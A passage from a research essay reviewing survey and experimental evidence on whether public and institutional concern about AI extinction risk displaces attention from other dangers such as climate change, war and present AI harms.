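| The same (1 to 10) | – | – | +0.14 (0.56) |
| Likelihood of immediate risks (1 to 10) | – | +0.36 (0.37) | +0.07 (0.71) |
| Impact of immediate risks (1 to 10) | – | −0.42 (0.051) | +0.11 (0.67) |

People who read the existential headlines thought AI more capable of causing a catastrophe. The only sign that this distracted them from immediate risks came in May, when they rated the impact of those risks 0.42 points lower. That result narrowly missed significance after the adjustment, and in June the rating rose slightly. The June estimate has a margin of error of about 0.3 points either way, calculated from the unadjusted p-value of 0.45. It is therefore hard to reconcile with a fall as large as May's, but is consistent with a fall of up to about 0.2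 points.

Two changes between the experiments could explain some of the difference. Half of the May participants were British, while everyone in June was American. Each May participant rated only one randomly chosen statement about each kind of outcome, while those in June rated every statement.

The February experiment suggests the opposite. The existential headlines raised ratings of AI's capability to cause immediate harm by 0.18 points, almost two-thirds of their effect on ratings of existential risk. Affect generalization predicts such an increase, but in June the increase was smaller and no longer significant.

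Participants in June thought AI was more likely to cause immediate harm than an existential catastrophe, whichever headlines they had read. Hoes and Gilardi describe people as much more concerned about immediate risks. This goes a little further than the ratings support, since someone can think fraud is much more likely than extinction and still fear extinction more. Participants also rated the two kinds of risk as roughly equal in impact, perhaps because a ten-point scale is too short to show the difference between extinction and a biased algorithm.

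Arvind Narayanan, who had made the distraction claim with Lazar and Howard in 2023, praised the paper when it came out and wrote that he had been wrong. He added that he had changed his mind more than a year earlier, so the paper was not the reason.

The experiments have clear limits. Participants read five headlines once, whereas the public has been hearing warnings about AI for years. They were recruited through Prolific, a paid survey site, and answered in 2024, well before the escapes and resignations of 2026. The published results cover opinions, not behavior. Hoes and Gilardi recorded whether people signed a petition for responsible AI development, but their article doesn't report the result. The evidence fits Hoes's statement in a University of Zurich press release that discussion of long-term risks does not "automatically" come at the expense of alertness to present problems.

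Hoes and Gilardi also measured the importance people gave to other societal issues, which is the most relevant outcome for the argument that AI distracts from nuclear war or the climate. The article does not report that result either, though another researcher could calculate it from the public data. The published findings suggest that fear of an AI catastrophe does little to reduce concern about AI's other harms, but they do not show how it affects concern about anything else.

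### Climate worry during the pandemic

Real crises provide some of the missing evidence, because they involve separate dangers and months of exposure. Most of the research concerns climate change. Evensen and colleagues surveyed the same 1,858 British residents in April 2019 and June 2020, three months into lockdown. If people have a finite pool of worry, a deadly disease and a damaged economy should have used up much of it.

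Concern about the climate hardly changed. Participants rated the seriousness of climate change in four ways, and only the rating for "you and your family" fell, by 0.1 points on a five-point scale. They became very slightly more convinced that climate change is real and that humans cause it. When asked which was the bigger threat to the future of the world, 55 percent chose climate change and 33 percent chose COVID-19. When the question was about the UK alone, they were almost evenly split between the two.

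The two surveys were 14 months apart, so they could have missed a rise in concern in 2019 that reversed in 2020. Climate strikes, Extinction Rebellion protests and the Australian wildfires all took place during that period. Evensen and colleagues doubt that these events made much difference, because hearing about them was not associated with any significant change in how serious people thought climate change was. They suggest instead that climate change may have become a "permanent member" of many people's pool of worry.

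If so, the result may not apply to AI. A concern that people have held for a decade can persist through a pandemic, but a newer one, whether about deepfakes or a machine takeover, might be easier to displace.

Weber helped to test her own hypothesis in *Examining evidence for the Finite Pool of Worry* (Sisco, Constantino and colleagues, 2023), which used surveys, news articles and Twitter posts from the United States, Italy and China. As people paid more attention to COVID-19 and worried more about it, they paid less attention to climate change but did not worry less about it. An earlier poster from the project, *A Finite Pool of Worry or a Finite Pool of Attention?* (Sisco, Constantino and colleagues, 2020), describes about 15,000 survey responses gathered from December 2019 to August 2020. When a person's worry about COVID-19 rose, their worry about climate change tended to be higher too.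 Worry about terrorism, which has little to do with a virus, also rose with the number of COVID-19 cases.

The team compared people with themselves, which matters because some people worry about everything. *Climate Anxiety in Perspective* (Ogunbode, Player and colleagues, 2025) describes a survey of 539 young Britons in which those who often worried about climate change also worried more often about the economy, politics, COVID-19 and their relationships. That pattern could appear even if each person had a fixed amount of worry, as long as some people had more than others.

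### War in Ukraine

In January 2022 YouGov asked Britons which causes of human extinction they thought most likely. Nuclear war came first with 43 percent, just ahead of climate change with 42. After Russia invaded Ukraine the following month, the share naming nuclear war rose to 61 percent. The share naming climate change barely changed, at 41 percent, and neither did the shares for other causes.

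Respondents could name more than one cause, so they could add nuclear war without dropping climate change. The poll also measured what people thought was likely, which is not quite the same as what worried them. Even so, the results are some evidence against the view that greater alarm about one extinction risk must reduce alarm about others. They also count against the idea that fear spreads, since the share naming nuclear war rose by 18 points and the share naming pandemics did not rise. Support for a government plan against nuclear war rose by eight points, with no increase for the other plans in the survey.

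Worry about climate change grew across the European Union after Russia invaded Ukraine. Stefkovics (2025), in *Climate Change Worry before and during the Russo-Ukrainian War*, compared surveys from January and fall 2022, with 27,000 respondents in total. Worry rose in 19 of the 27 member states and stayed the same in the other eight. But Europe had a summer of record heat between the two surveys, which could have raised worry regardless of the war. The increase was slightly smaller in countries closer to the fighting, so the war may have held it back a little there.

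*Beyond the finite pool of worry* (Błaszczyk and Dyczek, 2025) analyzes telephone interviews with 2,014 Ukrainian adults from September and October 2023. Respondents rated how much the war had changed their lives on a scale from 0 to 10, and slightly more than half chose 10. They also said how worried they were about suffering bad weather linked to climate change within three years.

Among people who said the war had completely changed their lives, about 56 percent were highly worried about such weather, compared with 44 percent of those who rated the war's effect at 5 or below. After adjustment for age, sex and region, the first group's odds of high rather than low concern were 2.35 times the second group's. People who rated the war's effect from 6 to 9 did not differ significantly from the second group.

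Błaszczyk and Dyczek suggest that seeing power stations and other infrastructure collapse may make other disasters easier to imagine. Another explanation is that anxious people give high answers to both questions. The researchers interviewed everyone once, during the war, so they cannot tell whether the most affected people already worried more about the climate before it began. Some respondents may also have been thinking of environmental damage from the fighting. The study is therefore good evidence that people in extreme danger can still worry about something more distant, but weak evidence that war increases such worry.

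### When worry did fall

Recessions provide some of the best evidence for a finite pool of worry. The research network Climate Strategies summarizes a study of more than 155,000 people in 28 European countries between 2008 and 2017. The study found that concern about climate change tended to fall in hard economic times, and that rising unemployment could cause a strong short-term decline. Evensen and colleagues review research on the 2008 recession, which also found that some people expressed their reduced concern as doubt that climate change was real or severe.

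A recession gives people something else to worry about, but it also leaves them with less money, and many climate policies raise prices. Someone who has lost a job has a reason to oppose a fuel tax, and perhaps to doubt the problem the tax is supposed to solve. Climate concern could fall for that reason even if people's capacity for worry were unlimited.

The pandemic also reduced environmental concern in some places. Błaszczyk and Dyczek mention a small drop in climate concern in Norway, and *Impact of the COVID-19 pandemic on the willingness to sacrifice* cites survey data showing that environmental concern declined in Austria.

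Air pollution in China provides a different kind of test, because people can see and smell it. *Cross-crisis effects of COVID-19 on air pollution risk perception and mental stress* (Liu, Bi and colleagues, 2026) compared surveys of Nanjing residents from 2018–2019 and 2022. People saw air pollution as significantly less of a risk during the pandemic, and were more willing to accept any given level of it. Cleaner air between the surveys may not explain the change, because people's estimated exposure did not predict how risky they thought the pollution was.

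Liu and colleagues interpret the result as support for the finite pool of worry. However, the two surveys reached different people, the first in person and the second online, and people may answer an interviewer differently from a web form. They adjusted for this statistically but accept that they cannot prove the pandemic caused the change.

They also cite the World Risk Poll, an international survey that asks people to name the greatest source of risk in their daily lives. Between 2019 and 2021, the share naming health rose from 14.7 to 19.6 percent, while the share naming pollution fell from 0.62 to 0.38 percent. This is much weaker evidence, because each person could name only one risk. When more people choose health, fewer must choose other risks, even if nobody has become less worried about anything. The same limitation applies to polls about AI that allow only one answer.

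### Attention is scarcer than worry

People remained concerned about the climate during the pandemic but talked about it much less. Evensen and colleagues found that, among almost 124 million UK tweets, the share containing the word "climate" fell by more than half, from 0.145 percent in the year before March 2020 to 0.064 percent in the six months after. Sisco and colleagues concluded that people may have a finite pool of attention, but that evidence for a finite pool of worry is limited.

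The drop was even steeper on Facebook. In *Large-scale decrease in the social salience of climate change*, Spisak, State and colleagues (2022) examined all the links that Americans shared on the site between August 2019 and December 2020. On a typical day before late March 2020, about 0.25 percent of links mentioned climate change or global warming. Over the next four and a half months the figure was 0.05 percent, a fall of 80 percent. The number of climate links also fell, so the percentage did not drop merely because people were sharing more links about COVID-19.

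Climate links then rebounded in the fall, during a record wildfire season, especially in the western states where the fires were burning. The rebound did not last, but attention had been available all along, and a dramatic event could bring it back even during the pandemic.

Spisak and colleagues prefer this kind of data to surveys because people may tell a pollster they care about the climate but do little about it. That is reasonable, but sharing a link doesn't measure worry either. A person can be very worried about a sick parent without ever posting about it.

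Given this distinction, one version of the claim that AI risk distracts from other dangers can be true while the other is false. Someone who reads about extinction may be just as disturbed by deepfakes as before but spend the evening discussing superintelligence. The neighbors in Prideaux's scene may likewise have been distracted from the floods in Nepal without caring less about them.

Surveys are poorly suited to detecting whether worry about one danger distracts people from another, because asking about a danger makes people think about it. Hoes and Gilardi asked participants directly about the immediate risks of AI, so participants could hardly neglect them. Their answers may not reflect what people think about without a prompt. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (2025) notes that most of the public favors strong regulation of AI but ranks the issue low among public concerns.

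Institutions' attention may also be more limited than individuals'. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a review of research on how people see AI as humanlike, concludes that Hoes and Gilardi's results are evidence against a simple distraction effect on individuals but don't settle what happens to funding, expertise and regulators' attention. It also cites an argument by Domínguez Hernández and colleagues that influential plans for governing AI can leave out documented harms.

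### Does the other-dangers argument reduce concern about AI?

Nearly all of this research is about whether fear of one danger lowers concern about another. Telling people that another danger matters more, as critics of AI doom do, is slightly different. No published experiment seems to have tested whether hearing this makes people less concerned about AI.

In Hoes and Gilardi's experiments, one group read only about AI's immediate risks. Comparing that group's ratings of existential risk with the control group's would show whether news of present harms makes extinction seem less likely or less serious, but Hoes and Gilardi report regression results only for the existential headlines. Even that comparison would not test the effect of arguing that other dangers matter more, because a headline about bias is not an argument that bias matters more than extinction.

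Climate research has a closer parallel. *Unveiling the global nexus*, a study of the pandemic and climate policy, cites research from the COVID-19 period that found that describing climate change as a secondary issue reduced support for measures against it.

A large European experiment found something similar. According to LMU's *Climate policy* (2024), a news item from the University of Munich, Laura Seelkopf, Julian Limberg and Philipp Genschel found that current crises weaken support for climate action. They surveyed more than 21,000 people in 17 countries in April 2022, dividing them at random into groups that read slightly different sentences before a question about taxes on fossil fuels:

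| What people read first | Support for fuel taxes |
|---|---|
| No mention of any crisis | about 28 percent |
| A reminder of climate change | about 40 percent |
| The reminder, plus a statement that the damage may be far off and uncertain | about 37 percent |
| The reminder, plus a mention of COVID-19 or of Russian aggression | about 30 percent |

Mentioning another crisis removed almost all the support the reminder had added, whereas saying that the harm was distant and uncertain removed only about a quarter of it. If people respond to AI in the same way, "other dangers matter more" would be a more effective reply to a warning than "it is too early to worry", regardless of which argument is better.

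The second crisis canceled the effect of the reminder but did not push support below its starting point. This suggests that it distracted people from the climate without changing what they thought of it. When the researchers asked about all three crises later in the survey, people tended to call each one highly important. They could evidently regard several dangers as serious and still become less willing to pay for action against one of them.

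Not every experiment has found this effect. In *War and pandemic do not jeopardize Germans' willingness to support climate measures*, Rinscheid and Koos surveyed 5,438 Germans in 2022 and found that the economic effects of the war in Ukraine did not reduce their willingness to change their own behavior for the climate. The two results may be compatible, since a person may be willing to drive less but not to pay a higher tax.

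A single argument may also do little to change people's priorities. In five studies with 2,147 people in the United States and China, reasoned arguments had little effect on how important people thought preventing extinction was compared with other issues. But those studies dealt with extinction in general, and opinions about AI may be less settled.

An experiment on AI could follow the European one. Everyone would read the same warning about AI. One group would then read that nuclear war is the greater danger, and another would read a passage about nuclear war that made no comparison. Any difference between the groups would come from the argument, not just from the mention of nuclear war. The researchers should ask about worry and spending for both dangers, because people who hear the argument might become less willing to pay for AI safety without becoming more willing to pay for arms control.

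## How does the public rank AI among other dangers?

In April 2023, 46 percent of Americans told YouGov that they were very or somewhat concerned about AI ending the human race. That same month, Rethink Priorities asked Americans for the single most likely cause of human extinction, and about 4 percent chose AI. The two results are compatible, because a person can be concerned about extinction from AI and still think another cause is more likely.

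### How the question changes the answer

In a rating question, people judge each danger separately, so they can be concerned about several at once. YouGov asked 1,000 American citizens how concerned they were about each of nine possible causes of extinction. One in ten were at least somewhat concerned about all nine, including an alien invasion. AI came fifth, behind nuclear weapons, world war, pandemics and climate change.

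A forced-choice question allows only one answer, so it doesn't record people's second choices. In Rethink Priorities' poll of 2,444 adults, only 4 percent chose AI when asked such a question, but many more took extinction from AI seriously, since 22 percent thought it at least moderately likely within 50 years.

In *British public perception of existential risks*, Elsey and Moss (2024) asked 1,452 British adults to write down, without a list to choose from, the three things most likely to cause human extinction in the next 100 years. They compared the answers with those from an earlier British poll in which YouGov had supplied a list.

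| Question | AI | Nuclear war | Climate change |
|---|---|---|---|
| How concerned are you about each one? (YouGov, US, 2023) | 46% | 66% | 52% |
| Which one is most likely? (Rethink Priorities, US, 2023) | 4% | 42% | second place |
| Choose up to three from a list (YouGov, Britain, 2023) | 17% | 55% | 38% |
| Name three without a list (Elsey and Moss, Britain, 2024) | 9% | 42% | 58% |

Only the open question measures salience, or how readily people think of an issue without prompting. The share of people who named AI was about half as large without a list. Climate change, pandemics and asteroids were all named more often without one, partly because most people filled in all three blanks, while YouGov's respondents chose about two items on average. Nuclear war was named less often, but many people wrote only "war", which Elsey and Moss counted separately. They suggest that people either don't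 think of AI until a pollster mentions it or fear looking silly if they bring it up.

Even this question prompted people to think about extinction, so it cannot show how often they think about AI on an ordinary day. Rethink Priorities came closer in its American poll. It pointed out that "concerned" could mean that people think extinction from AI is likely, that they think it would be terrible, or that they feel anxious about it. So it asked how much people worried in daily life about the negative effects of AI, and 72 percent said only a little or not at all. It didn't ask the same question about nuclear war, and perhaps few people worry much about that in daily life either.

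YouGov also checked whether its questions had produced the high level of concern. In an earlier poll of 20,810 adults, the question about extinction had come after one that mentioned "profound risks to society and humanity". For the new poll, YouGov moved that question later, let people answer that AI could not possibly end humanity, and listed AI among the other threats. The level of concern was 46 percent in both polls.

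Naming a cause seems to raise concern, however. Early in the new poll, 43 percent said they were concerned about the end of the human race. Later, 66 percent said they were concerned about nuclear weapons causing it. Anyone concerned about extinction by nuclear weapons should also be concerned about extinction in general, so mentioning nuclear weapons must have prompted some of that concern. The 46 percent concerned about AI causing extinction probably include some people who had never worried about it before YouGov asked.

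### Polls from 2024 to 2026

AI also ranked below climate change and pandemics in a poll that reached beyond the United States and Britain. The Elders, a group of former world leaders founded by Nelson Mandela, commissioned it for *Existential threats*, and it covered 10,659 people in the United States, South Africa, Brazil, India and Indonesia in August 2024. Seventy-six percent called climate change a significant threat, 71 percent said so of pandemics and 60 percent of AI. Nuclear weapons can't be ranked with these, because respondents were asked a different question about them, whether they were a source of insecurity. Fifty-eight percent said they were, but some of the others could dread nuclear war and still believe that their own country's weapons make it safer.

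In 2026 the research firm Public First polled more than 18,000 people in 15 countries. Zhang and Johnson report in *AI becomes a top global concern* that just over a third put AI development among their top concerns for the next five years, placing it ahead of immigration, energy security and rivalry between nations. "AI development" covers much more than extinction, and people's most common fears included job losses, misuse and loss of control.

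Americans and Canadians were the most pessimistic about what AI would do to society, while Nigerians were the most hopeful, followed by people in Vietnam, India and Brazil. The Elders' poll included two of those last four countries, so its average may understate concern in richer countries.

Public First also polled 2,064 American adults for Politico on September 13–15, 2026, days after Coxon's resignation. The Express Tribune's *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity* (2026) reports that 26 percent saw a moderate risk of advanced AI destroying humanity, 20 percent saw a significant risk, and 17 percent called it "almost certain". One American in six probably doesn't really expect this, and some people may have picked the strongest answer to show alarm. About half of respondents thought the AI leaders issuing warnings believed them, while 26 percent thought the warnings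 were marketing.

Two weeks later, Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) found that 73 percent of Americans were concerned that AI could threaten human survival. Fifty-two percent were more worried about humans using AI to harm humanity, and 33 percent were more worried about AI agents doing so on their own. This result only weakly supports critics who put present harms first, because humans could also use AI to cause a catastrophe.

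Concern about AI may well have risen in the summer of 2026, but these three polls cannot show by how much because they asked different questions. In a poll for The Argument's *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care* (2026), which ran from May 29 to June 3, 27 percent of registered voters thought AI was likely to cause human extinction. By mid-September, 63 percent saw at least a moderate risk in Politico's poll, and by the end of the month 73 percent were concerned in Quinnipiac's. A person who puts the chance of extinction at 10 percent could answer "unlikely" to the first poll, "moderate" to Politico and "very concerned" to Quinnipiac without changing their mind.

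### Liberals and conservatives

Since 2023, YouGov has asked several times about AI ending the human race, so its polls are better evidence of change. *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity*, which YouGov published in September 2026, reports that concern rose from 42 percent in 2023 to 61 percent among liberals but barely changed among conservatives, from 45 percent to 44.

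Concern among all Americans fell from 46 percent in April 2023 to 43 percent that November (YouGov, 2023). It was 37 percent in March 2025 and 43 percent that June (YouGov, 2025). Most of the increase among liberals therefore probably came after the spring of 2025.

Some of the partisan gap seems to have opened before the warnings of September 2026. Earlier that year, when YouGov asked about "a technology" ending the human race, without naming AI, 46 percent of Democrats and 37 percent of Republicans were concerned. In the Politico poll, 70 percent of people who voted for Kamala Harris in 2024 and 60 percent of Trump voters saw at least a moderate risk from AI. The difference was larger on policy, with 58 percent of Harris voters and 44 percent of Trump voters favoring a pause in development.

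President Trump has dismissed warnings about existential risk and promoted AI as an economic priority. Liberals may have become more alarmed partly because they distrust him, and conservatives might have become more alarmed too if he had taken the warnings seriously. The polls don't test either idea, but they show that conservatives are no less concerned than they were in 2023, so the split did not come from the two groups moving in opposite directions.

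A forced-choice question could hide this split or even reverse it. In Rethink Priorities' 2023 poll, about 3 percent of Democrats and 6 percent of Republicans picked AI as the most likely cause of extinction. This does not necessarily mean Republicans were more afraid of AI, because far more Democrats chose climate change and the question allowed only one answer. Elsey and Moss saw something similar in Britain, where voters for Reform UK, a right-wing party, tended to name AI most often. These voters were much less likely to name climate change, which may have left room for AI in their answers.

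### AI, war and climate change on one list

The newest survey with AI, war, nuclear weapons and climate change on one list appears to be Chapman University's annual study of what Americans fear. Chapman surveyed 1,221 adults in April 2026 and published the results in October. The Japanese website カラパイア, in *アメリカ人が恐れるものトップ10、AIへの不安が初めてランクイン* (2026), gives the share of people who said they were afraid of each item in the top ten:

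| Fear | Share |
|---|---|
| Corrupt government officials | 61.1% |
| The United States in another world war | 58.0% |
| AI harming politics | 51.9% |
| A loved one becoming seriously ill | 51.8% |
| A loved one dying | 50.6% |
| Economic or financial collapse | 50.6% |
| AI hurting the economy | 49.7% |
| Government tracking of personal data | 48.9% |
| Biological warfare | 48.2% |
| A terrorist attack | 47.3% |

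Marketplace's *AI is high on the list of what Americans fear most* (2026) places climate change further down, inside the top 25, close to Iran using nuclear weapons and just ahead of AI replacing people at work and harming personal relationships. Americans feared some effects of AI more than climate change and others slightly less. None of the AI fears near the top was about extinction, so the survey doesn't contradict the earlier polls in which people thought nuclear war and climate change were more likely to end humanity.

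*Americans Are Officially More Scared of AI* (Tangermann, 2026) compared the results with the fear of a loved one getting cancer, but Chapman had asked about serious illness, and the difference was a tenth of a percentage point. With 1,221 respondents, each figure has a margin of error of nearly three points, so third and seventh place are statistically tied. AI hurting the economy ranked below a loved one's illness.

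AI also entered the top ten for the first time in large part because other fears fell. It ranked third in 2026 with 51.9 percent, which would not have made the top ten a year earlier, when the tenth-ranked fear in Chapman University's *The Chapman Survey of American Fears, Wave 11* (2025) stood at 52.7 percent. Between the two surveys, fear of a loved one's serious illness dropped by seven points and fear of economic collapse by almost eight. Chapman also seems to have added questions about AI, as its 2025 list appears to have had only one, about AI replacing people at work.

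A difference in who answered the survey is at least as likely to explain those drops as a finite pool of worry, in which fear of AI pushed out other fears. It is hard to see why news about chatbots would make people less afraid of a relative dying. Fear of another world war rose by almost three points in the same year, and Christopher Bader, who founded the Chapman survey, suggested that the conflict with Iran was responsible.

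Chapman University's 2024 and 2025 surveys can be compared more directly because they asked about the same items. *The Chapman Survey of American Fears, Wave 10* (2024) found that 46.8 percent of Americans feared AI replacing people at work, and this rose to 49.2 percent in 2025. Fear of climate change affecting where people live rose from 38.4 to 41.5 percent, and fear of Russia using nuclear weapons fell from 55.8 to 53.7 percent. All three changes are small enough to be due to chance.

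Such trends could not prove that AI displaced other worries even if they were larger and all went in the same direction. Each survey reached different people, so nobody knows whether the people who became more afraid of AI also became less afraid of something else. Other events also change fears. Between 2024 and 2025, the share of Americans who feared being unemployed rose from 30.1 to 44.6 percent, which could by itself have made more people afraid of losing work to AI. Experiments like the one by Hoes and Gilardi avoid both problems by assigning people at random to read about AI.

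### Why people who fear AI vote on other issues

In The Argument's poll of 3,008 registered voters, only 6 percent named AI as one of their two top issues. Of all voters, 27 percent thought AI was likely to cause human extinction, made up of 25 percent who did not name AI as a top issue and about 2 percent who did. So roughly 7 percent of those who thought extinction likely named AI, hardly more than the 6 percent among voters in general.

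The November 2026 midterm elections fit this pattern. In PBS News' *AP Voter Poll* (2026), about four in ten voters called the economy the most important issue facing the country, and about three in ten chose the state of democracy. That left about three in ten for all other issues combined, including AI, climate change and war. *Economy Ranks as Top Issue in Midterms for All Voters* (Hartig, 2026) also found that the economy ranked first among supporters of both parties. EconoTimes' *Costs and Health Care Lead Voter Concerns Before U.S. Midterms* (2026) describes a survey in which the economy and living costs came well ahead of AI, less than two months after Coxon's post.

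These results are less contradictory than they look. Someone who expects AI to destroy humanity in fifty years can still worry more about paying for groceries this week. Voters also have no reason to choose a candidate based on AI if both candidates have the same position on it, or none. They can rank AI low and still support action on it. In the Quinnipiac poll, 86 percent of Americans wanted AI companies to meet independent safety standards even if that slowed development.

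Some concern about AI may also be counted under other issues. In a June 2025 survey of about 10,000 people in the United States, Britain, France, Germany and Poland, respondents ranked AI below war, climate change, mental health and unemployment as a problem, yet 57 percent were concerned about its effect on jobs. *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, which draws on the survey, concludes that most people see AI as part of a wider set of pressures that make life less secure. An office worker who fears losing her job to AI might well tell a pollster that her top issue is the economy.

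The paper gives three psychological reasons why warnings of extinction don't move people to act. Reminders of death make people defensive, so they dismiss the message. People underestimate exponential growth, so forecasts of rapid AI progress seem unrealistic to them. Nobody has lived through an AI takeover, so people can't relate the idea to their own experience.

The point about death cannot explain why AI ranks below nuclear war, which would be just as deadly. Personal experience explains the ranking better. According to the paper, many viewers of *The Day After*, the film that frightened Americans about nuclear war in 1983, had lived through the Second World War, and schoolchildren still learn about Hiroshima. People can also see the floods and heat waves of climate change for themselves.

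An October 2025 survey of 1,063 Americans tested which warnings about AI work better. It used 18 messages on six themes: jobs, children, inequality, mental health, weapons of mass destruction and existential risk. Respondents saw four messages at a time and picked the most and least compelling. Messages about jobs ranked first overall, those about children also did well, and those about existential risk came last. Existential risk was the worst or second-worst theme in most groups, though it ranked fourth among people aged 18 to 24.

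The researchers want the public to demand action on AI, including its catastrophic risks, so they had no obvious reason to want messages about existential risk to rank low. But this kind of test only ranks messages against each other, so a warning about extinction could finish last and still persuade many people to call their representative. Each theme also had only three messages, and one badly received message about an AI therapist lowered the overall score for mental health. The test also predates the incidents and warnings of 2026.

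Lakshya Jain, who directs political data at The Argument, expects voters to care more about AI once they see its effects in their own lives. He compares it with abortion, because polls didn't show how badly the end of *Roe v. Wade* would hurt Republicans in 2022 until after the Supreme Court had overturned it. Data centers may already be having a similar, smaller effect. EconoTimes mentions a poll in which 72 percent of people opposed one in their community, though many of them may have been thinking of noise and electricity bills rather than extinction.

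## Has the argument changed what governments, funders and the press attend to?

Voters who fear AI mostly vote on other issues, but legislators, grantmakers and editors decide which problems get laws, grants and front-page coverage. Concern about AI catastrophe may have taken their time away from other problems, as critics say. The critics' argument may also have reduced action on AI catastrophe. For example, a government could neglect biased algorithms one year because everyone is talking about extinction, then neglect the risk of extinction two years later because ministers have decided that the talk was a distraction.

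### Why news space and legislative time run out

People can worry about both nuclear war and deepfakes, but news outlets have limited room to cover them. Zhu (1992), in *Issue Competition and Attention Distraction*, reported that an American network newscast ran for about 22 minutes without commercials, enough for 12 to 15 stories, and that the front page of The New York Times usually had room for seven or eight. Cable channels and newsletters added space, but Zhu saw little evidence that they increased the number of issues in the news. When pollsters let people name as many important issues as they liked, the average person named no more than four or five. Lawmakers' attention is similarly limited, and they also have to agree on a single budget.

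Zhu tested whether issues really take attention from each other, using the three that worried Americans most between June 1990 and April 1991: the federal budget deficit, the Persian Gulf conflict and the recession. The study compared 16 national polls with 48 weeks of front pages and evening newscasts. In simplified form, its model is:

> change in concern about an issue = b × Σ(M × Q) − c × Σ(N × P)

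M is recent news coverage of the issue, and Q is the share of people whose main concern is a competing issue. Their product represents the people whom the coverage could win over. N is recent coverage of a competing issue, and P is the share of people already concerned about the first issue, so the second term represents the people the first issue could lose. The numbers b and c measure how strong the two effects are.

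After Iraq invaded Kuwait in August 1990, war news drew public concern away from the deficit, and deficit news drew it back around the federal government shutdown that October. But news about either one increased concern about the recession, perhaps because reporters kept speculating about the effect on the economy.

Zhu counted four of the six relationships as competition, though only the two between the deficit and the war were statistically significant. Respondents also had to name the most important problem, a forced choice that builds in some competition. Three decades later, Peng and Zhu (2022), in *Competition, Cooperation, and Coexistence*, examined Gallup polls from 1958 to 2020 and again found that issues mostly compete for the American public's attention, but those polls also used the most-important-problem question.

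Related issues need not compete for coverage. Zhu cites a study in which news coverage of AIDS, cancer and sexually transmitted diseases was either independent or mutually reinforcing. Coverage of extinction risk and of biased hiring software may also be mutually reinforcing, since a reporter who starts covering AI because of one can go on to cover the other.

Subjects can also compete for attention within a single story. After the Sewol ferry sank in South Korea in 2014, media coverage of the government's failings displaced coverage of the ferry's owner, and vice versa, whatever the news outlet's politics. Ball's complaint about stories of AI that has "gone rogue" is about a similar competition between the software and the company behind it.

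Attention to a problem fades even when no other problem competes with it. In 1972 the economist Anthony Downs described an "issue-attention cycle", which the blog post *Issue-attention cycle* (2018) quotes. A problem exists for years while only experts worry about it. Then a dramatic event alarms the public, and people are confident that they can solve it. They gradually realize what a solution would cost, lose interest, and move on to something newer. Downs thought this happened mainly to problems that hurt a minority, that arise from arrangements that benefit a majority or a powerful group, and that are not exciting in themselves.

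Wage theft by scheduling software and bias in lending fit that description well. Coverage of them could therefore decline even if nobody had mentioned extinction, so a critic who blames the decline on talk of AI doom has to rule out the possibility that people simply lost interest.

Downs added that the agencies and programs created at the height of public interest usually survive it. *In Search of the Issue-Attention Cycle* (Peters and Hogwood, 1985) checked this against 2,071 occasions between 1933 and 1982 when the US government created, replaced or abolished an organization. Most policy areas had a clear peak decade. In the areas where the records allowed a comparison, such as defense and welfare, activity was on average 66 percent higher after the peak than before it. A few months of alarm about AI could thus affect policy for many years, for better or worse, if a government set up an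 institution during that time.

### Britain's turn toward safety

Britain's record in 2023 is the best documented case of concern about catastrophic risk displacing other work. The House of Lords Communications and Digital Committee's *Large language models and generative AI* (2024) gives the dates. In April 2023 the government announced £100 million for a taskforce to build up British AI capabilities and encourage companies to adopt safe models. In July it disbanded the AI Council, a group of outside advisers. By September the taskforce had a new name that reflected its focus on the risks of frontier AI, and the advisory board of the Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation no longer existed. In November, at the Bletchley Park summit on AI safety, the government turned the taskforce into the AI Safety Institute, with a budget of about £400 million to the end of the decade. The taskforce's original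 work on adoption went back to a government department.

The computer scientist Wendy Hall told the committee that the government had "pivoted" to a narrow focus on safety and security risks. The minister responsible, Viscount Camrose, said the advisory bodies had closed because the government needed to be more agile, not because it had lost interest in responsible innovation. The government's chief scientific adviser said the work remained balanced even though the rhetoric had changed. The committee cited several programs as evidence of balance, including a £400,000 competition on fairness in AI. The Safety Institute's budget for its first two years was 250 times that amount, though the institute also planned to study harms to society.

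So priorities changed quickly, but much of the work that became less of a priority was promoting AI. The AI Council's job included encouraging businesses to use AI, and Hall's examples of slipping priorities were skills, adoption by industry and support for disrupted sectors. The loss of the data ethics board is closer to what the critics complained about. Ian Hogarth, the entrepreneur who led the taskforce, also spoke of an urgent "national security challenge", so fear of extinction was not the only motive.

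### Grunewald's five kinds of evidence

Grunewald's 2023 analysis, which Swoboda and colleagues relied on, is still the widest search for signs of displacement. He looked at policies, internet searches, social media followers, funding and the history of environmentalism. Grunewald works on AI governance and said he was closer to the people worried about extinction than to their critics.

He pointed out that even Joy Buolamwini, a critic of the extinction debate, called President Biden's 2023 executive order "quite comprehensive". Between June and November of that year, members of Congress also introduced bipartisan bills on deepfakes, workers' rights, privacy and interference in elections. Introducing a bill takes far less time than passing one, so these bills show what interested lawmakers more than how they spent legislative time.

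Grunewald counted the Bletchley summit as weak evidence on the other side. Three of its four roundtables on risk covered subjects connected with existential risk, and the fourth covered democracy, civil rights and fairness. The organizers said other international talks and national governments were better placed to deal with present harms. That is a reasonable way to plan one summit, provided those other talks produce results.

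Grunewald used Google search data from January 2022 onward. He assumed that general interest in AI raises interest in both extinction and present harms, and tried to remove its influence. After this adjustment, a rise of one standard deviation in searches about existential risk went with a fall of 0.3 standard deviations in searches about copyright and a rise of 0.3 in searches for the Algorithmic Justice League, which Buolamwini founded. A rise of 0.3 standard deviations would move a topic from its median level to about the 62nd percentile. For most other topics, he couldn't distinguish the effect from zero.

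He named copyright as the one possible exception among present harms, but his figures also show a small fall of 0.1 standard deviations for "AI ethics", with a margin of error that excludes zero. Even so, searches for both topics were higher after the spring of 2023 than in the months before. He admits that the model is rough. It implies that interest in existential risk made people slightly less interested in Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher. The warnings of September 2026 would allow a second test, because they received much more publicity.

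The evidence from social media is weaker. Several critics of the extinction debate, including Emily Bender and Arvind Narayanan, gained Twitter followers faster during the publicity of spring 2023. But people seldom unfollow anyone, and some of the new followers may have wanted to read arguments about AI doom rather than about bias.

Funding is a better measure of attention. In 2021 the Ford Foundation gave the Algorithmic Justice League $570,000 over five years. In August 2023, after the extinction warnings, it gave the League $1.33 million over three years, about four times as much per year. Its grants to Gebru's institute, DAIR, rose from about $333,000 a year to $550,000. That November, ten American philanthropies promised more than $200 million for work on present harms but did not give a deadline.

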